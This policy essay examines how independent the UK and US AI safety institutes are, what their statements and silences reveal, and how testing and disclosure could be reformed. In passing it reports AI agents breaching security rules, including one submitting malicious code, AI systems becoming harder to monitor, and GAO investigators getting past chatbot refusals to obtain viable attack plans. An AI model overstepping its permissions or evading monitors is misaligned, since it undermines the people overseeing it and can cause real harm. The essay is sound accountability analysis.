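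A backbench bill from Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, would ban artificial superintelligence, which goes much further than anything the government has considered. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can overcome or sideline the human authorities responsible for Britain's security. ControlAI, a campaigning nonprofit, drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The Commons was due to debate it on 13 November, but such bills rarely become law without government support.

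The most detailed plan came that month from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the committee's report, which identifies ten weaknesses in British safeguards. The weaknesses include a lack of legal powers to access models and a lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require such checks and delay a model's release. The institute would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks society should accept.

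Separating the institute from the regulator has an advantage for testing, because developers may be franker with an institute that cannot punish them. The regulator would deal with any that refused to cooperate. The plan would do less to free the institute from ministers. The summary does not mention protection for the institute's directors or a right to publish without approval.

On 30 November, Burnham promised MPs a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a law to strengthen the cyber defences of essential services. The announcement from 10 Downing Street did not include a frontier AI bill.

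The table compares the two institutes as of the end of November 2026. UK AISI does better mainly because ministers have let it publish, and a future government could change that without passing a law.

| Test | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | **Moderate.** No director appears to have lost the job over a finding, but no law protects them. | **Weak.** The White House forced out one director after four days. |
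| Whom does the head report to? | **Weak.** The Cabinet Office, which also promotes the use of AI. | **Weak.** NIST formally, and reportedly a White House office too. |
| Who sets the budget? | **Moderate.** Ministers, who have recently increased it. | **Moderate.** Mostly Congress, which gives it far less money. |
| Who decides on publication? | **Moderate.** Ministers probably could stop a report, but the institute often publishes unwelcome findings. | **Weak.** White House officials reportedly ordered a halt in June 2026. |
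| Who can withdraw access? | **Weak.** Any developer, and the US government can ask developers to hold models back. | **Weak.** Any developer. |

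## How much should a reader infer from what an institute says, and what would make it more informative?

An institute's independence affects how much its statements can prove. If ministers or developers could make it praise any model, its praise would tell readers nothing about a particular one. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, makes this idea exact. A reader who hears a statement should multiply the odds that a claim is true by this ratio:

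(chance of the statement if the claim is true) ÷ (chance of the statement if the claim is false)

If a speaker is equally likely to make a statement whether a claim is true or false, the ratio of the two chances is 1 and the statement doesn't change the odds that the claim is true. A statement or a silence therefore supports a claim only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false.

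### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer withholds its evidence about a model's safeguards, and a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the evidence is adequate. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

The reader first learns that a government institute tested the model. If the institute is equally likely to test models with good and bad safeguards, this news should not change the reader's estimate of 80%.

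Now suppose the institute has read the withheld evidence and is free to publish its opinion. It endorses 90% of adequate cases, but also 20% of inadequate ones because it sometimes makes mistakes or gives in to pressure. If 80 out of 100 such cases are adequate, the institute endorses 72 of them, along with 4 of the 20 inadequate cases. The table shows what the reader should believe in each situation.

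| What the reader learns | Adequate cases | Inadequate cases | Chance that the evidence is adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute tested the model | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| The institute was free to publish and endorsed the evidence | 72 | 4 | About 95% |
| The institute was free to publish and stayed silent | 8 | 16 | About 33% |
| The institute may never speak, and stayed silent | 80 | 20 | 80% |

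Silence from a free institute should lower a reader's confidence, because such an institute usually endorses adequate evidence. The reader's average belief across the 76 endorsements and 24 silences is still 80%, so an endorsement can raise confidence only if its absence would lower it. A developer that wants that benefit has to accept the risk of silence.

Readers often don't know whether an institute was free to speak. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that a secret agreement forbade the institute from speaking, its silence lowers the reader's belief only to about 71%, because most silences would then come from institutes that could not have spoken, whatever they had found.

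Pressure to endorse makes both endorsement and silence less informative. If the institute endorsed 60% of inadequate cases instead of 20%, its endorsement would raise a reader's belief that a case is adequate to only 86%, and its silence would lower that belief to only 50%.

Even if a developer could veto unfavourable reports, the institute's endorsements would be just as informative. Readers could still infer bad news from the institute's silence, but only if they knew that it had finished its review and could have endorsed the evidence.

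### What real statements and silences are worth

Institutes often say that a test took place, as British officials did about both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. These statements may be slightly more informative than the one in the example, because testing can lead a developer to change a model. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A tested model may therefore have fewer faults than an untested one, though the developer can release it before finishing the fixes.

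An announcement that testers found weaknesses also does little to help readers tell a well-protected model from a poorly protected one. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star, so readers should expect the same announcement about almost any model.

Readers can infer something from UK AISI's silence, because it has a record of publishing bad news, such as its own testing accident in July 2026. It even disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026). But it might have struggled to keep the accident secret, since somebody had already publicly challenged the malicious code that one agent submitted to an open-source project.

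On 2 December 2026 UK AISI published another unwelcome finding, this time from its tests of unreleased models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. The institute could have withheld this more easily than the July incident. But the headline finding is about AI systems in general, so it probably embarrassed individual developers less than a report on one company's model would have.

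Readers can infer very little from CAISI's silence on unreleased American models. CAISI had already gone about 18 months without publishing a report devoted to such a model when White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing assessments.

An earlier case at its parent agency, NIST, also shows that an agency can withhold results for reasons unrelated to what it found. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, but NIST never published the report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

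### Has either institute confirmed a withheld passage?

Neither institute appears to have reached step 5 on the scale of disclosure, which is publicly confirming that a specific withheld passage is accurate and rightly withheld. A developer may have printed such a confirmation deep in a system card, but if so, it has attracted little notice.

The UK AI Security Institute came fairly close to vouching for OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts in its companion post of September 2025, where it wrote that it was "pleased" the companies had shared their insights. Anthropic also credited both institutes with improving its broader approach to security, beyond the particular flaws they found, but neither institute commented on that claim in its own September publication.

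A year later, the UK AISI director's letter about Mythos 5.1 also fell short. It repeated but did not confirm Anthropic's claim that no organisation outside the US had the model. The institute knew that it had not received the model, but it may not have known whether any other organisation outside the US had.

### What should an attestation contain?

A useful attestation makes a precise claim and gives readers enough background to judge how easily the institute could have been wrong. The table gives wording for an invented case, in which an institute has read a developer's confidential report on its safeguards and compared it with the public summary.

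| Item | Illustrative wording | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The summary is fair and omits no serious weakness described in the full report." | A vague assurance can't turn out to be false. |
| Model version | "The report concerns the version released on 3 March." | The developer may have tested an earlier version. |
| Material seen | "We read the full report and the records of 40 of its 200 tests." | The institute may have seen only a selection. |
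| Time allowed | "Four reviewers had 15 working days." | A short review misses more. |
| What the developer refused | "The developer declined to show us its log of past incidents." | The worst evidence may be in the missing material. |
| Who edited the text | "The developer requested three changes. We made one, to remove details of an attack." | Readers can see whether the developer softened the verdict. |
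| Dissent | "One reviewer thought the summary understated how often the monitor fails." | A single verdict can hide a disagreement. |

None of this would help anyone carry out an attack. The institute should fill in every line each time, even if only to write that nobody dissented or that the developer refused nothing. If it mentioned refusals only when it chose to, readers could not tell whether an omission meant the developer had refused nothing. The attestation should also lapse when the developer substantially changes the model or its safeguards.

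Developers might object to the line about refusals, because they have good reasons to withhold some material and could look guilty for doing so. The institute could give the developer's reason next to the refusal. Reviewers may also be less frank with one another if they expect their disagreements to be published, so the institute should leave out their names.

Even a perfect attestation would not show that a model is safe. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. A summary can fairly describe tests that poorly predict how the model behaves in ordinary use.

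### A right to publish

The simplest reform would be to add a right to publish to the access agreements. Before handing over a model or a confidential report, the developer would agree that the institute may publish its verdict, good or bad. The developer would have a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, to point out factual errors and details that would be dangerous to publish, but the institute would decide what to change.

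This needs no new law and would make silence easier to interpret, but developers might refuse to sign. NPR reported that outside evaluators face a "lopsided power dynamic" with AI companies, and the two institutes depend on the same companies for access. A company that disliked an institute's terms could also hire a private tester that accepted stricter confidentiality. In September 2026, executives of six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI and Anthropic have said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

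Publishing the institute's right to speak could also be unfair to a developer. If readers knew that the institute was free to speak, they might take its silence about a model as a bad sign when its staff were only busy with another one. The institute could prevent this by stating which reviews it had completed, which it had abandoned, and why.

An agreement with a developer also wouldn't protect an institute from its own government. White House officials reportedly ordered CAISI to halt its reports, and such an agreement could not have stopped them. An easier first step would be to publish the existing agreements, with any trade secrets removed, so that readers could at least learn whether the developer has a veto.

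### A basis in law

A law could protect an institute from its own government as well as from developers. It could give the institute's head a fixed term, require reports by a deadline, and list the permitted reasons for withholding parts of a report. It could also require an official to put their name to each omission.

Other industries offer precedents. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* compares AI testing with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits. These involve published criteria, public consultation, or records that courts, journalists and independent experts can eventually review, depending on the field. Executive Order 14409 instead leaves the most important judgements about powerful AI systems largely to a classified process.

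The comparison has limits. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A law that prescribed particular tests could soon require the wrong ones, so legislation should set rules for access and publication and let testers choose the methods. Published criteria may also help a developer train a model to pass the tests.

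Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that US officials could keep their hacking benchmarks classified but publish a simple threshold for review, such as an amount of computing power. US export controls on computer hardware already use similar public measures, such as processor speed. Developers would know in advance whether the government planned to review a model, but readers would still not see the results of the review.

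One bill before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, includes transparency requirements, independent audits and security tests for advanced systems. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. That would help lawmakers, but the notices would be private and so would not serve as public attestations.

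Legislation is slow and could make matters worse. A government could use it to make secrecy one of an institute's legal duties, and developers that had to cooperate might share only what the law required.

### Full reports after a delay

An institute could also publish a short attestation when a model launches and the full report some months later. Delaying the full report would suit findings that are dangerous only until somebody fixes the problem, as with coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

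Knowing that a full report would follow would also make reviewers' first statement more reliable, because they would expect outsiders to check it eventually. If this led reviewers in the earlier example to endorse 5% of inadequate cases instead of 20%, an endorsement would raise a reader's confidence that a case is adequate to about 99% instead of 95%.

The main drawback is that the details arrive late. After a year, most customers may have moved to a newer model, and the developer can reply that it has since improved its safeguards. The institute would also need to remove some passages permanently, because some details would still be hazardous. A jailbreak may work on the next model too, which gives a developer a reason to ask for another delay. The agreement should therefore set a deadline and allow extensions only for specific passages.

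### Federally funded research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research and policy group, published the most detailed recent American plan, Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, on 9 October 2026. It concerns the classified testing of models' hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that nobody outside this process can catch an error.

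Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would choose some of its federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for a government sponsor. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud computing services for government use.

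The research centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. They also already have secure facilities and technical staff. Liu acknowledges that another layer of assessment would take time and money, but considers both manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts.

The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. They would be checking the judgement of the NSA, which is part of their own sponsor, the Defense Department. Some developers may also be reluctant to trust them. Anthropic, for example, has been in a dispute with the Pentagon and might not want to give a Pentagon contractor confidential details of its models.

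Liu's plan would help officials more than the public. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early, which would make those decisions easier to challenge. But the plan does not appear to require the assessors to publish their findings. If it did, a centre could announce that it had checked the NSA's decision, and say whether it agreed, without revealing the classified questions.

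The Federation of American Scientists had proposed another solution in September, an independent clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. UK AISI and CAISI both test models without being paid by developers, so *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it argues that safety claims still rely entirely on developers' own evaluations or on outside assessors that developers choose. A clearinghouse could still make private evaluators less dependent on their clients, but whoever controlled its money would gain influence over the evaluators.

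### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, avoided the problem of getting access from developers by having its investigators pose as ordinary users. In spring 2026 they tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them plan attacks. The developers did not know about the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. GAO released its report on 18 November.

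Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, MeriTalk reported. All four produced usable information in under 12 hours. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the tests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals and deleted information, but investigators got past them with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and judged them largely viable.

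GAO named the four products it tested but labelled them Platforms A to D in its detailed findings. It also withheld its prompts and techniques because publishing them could help others repeat the experiment, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Kevin Walsh, the director responsible for the work, told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the research at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). GAO had no access agreement to protect, so an institute that keeps attack details secret is not always doing so for the developers' benefit.

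There is a strong case for hiding the prompts, but the case for hiding the platforms' names in the results is more mixed. Since all four products failed, an attacker would have learned little from the names. But readers might have compared the products unfairly, because each faced only one of the two scenarios. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare them.

The secrecy also made the work harder to check. Anthropic asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured how much the chatbots helped compared with an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that this comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate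 ChatGPT's contributions from material investigators had added.

One company pointed out to GAO that many of the more than 300 prompts had produced refusals, harmless answers or safer alternatives. That is relevant to how the product treats ordinary users, but an attacker can ignore those responses and use the harmful ones. OpenAI later repeated the requests behind 325 responses with GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer answers overall, but GAO did not verify this. By the time the public could read about the tests, all four companies claimed to have improved their products.

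Covert testing cannot replace an attestation. GAO could test only products already on sale, and it did not see the developers' internal evidence or unreleased models. When two companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

Covert tests after a model's release could instead check an institute's attestations. An institute might attest that a developer had good evidence for its claim that only experts could defeat its safeguards. If GAO's investigators then defeated the safeguards in a day with common techniques, readers would have reason to trust the institute's next attestation less.
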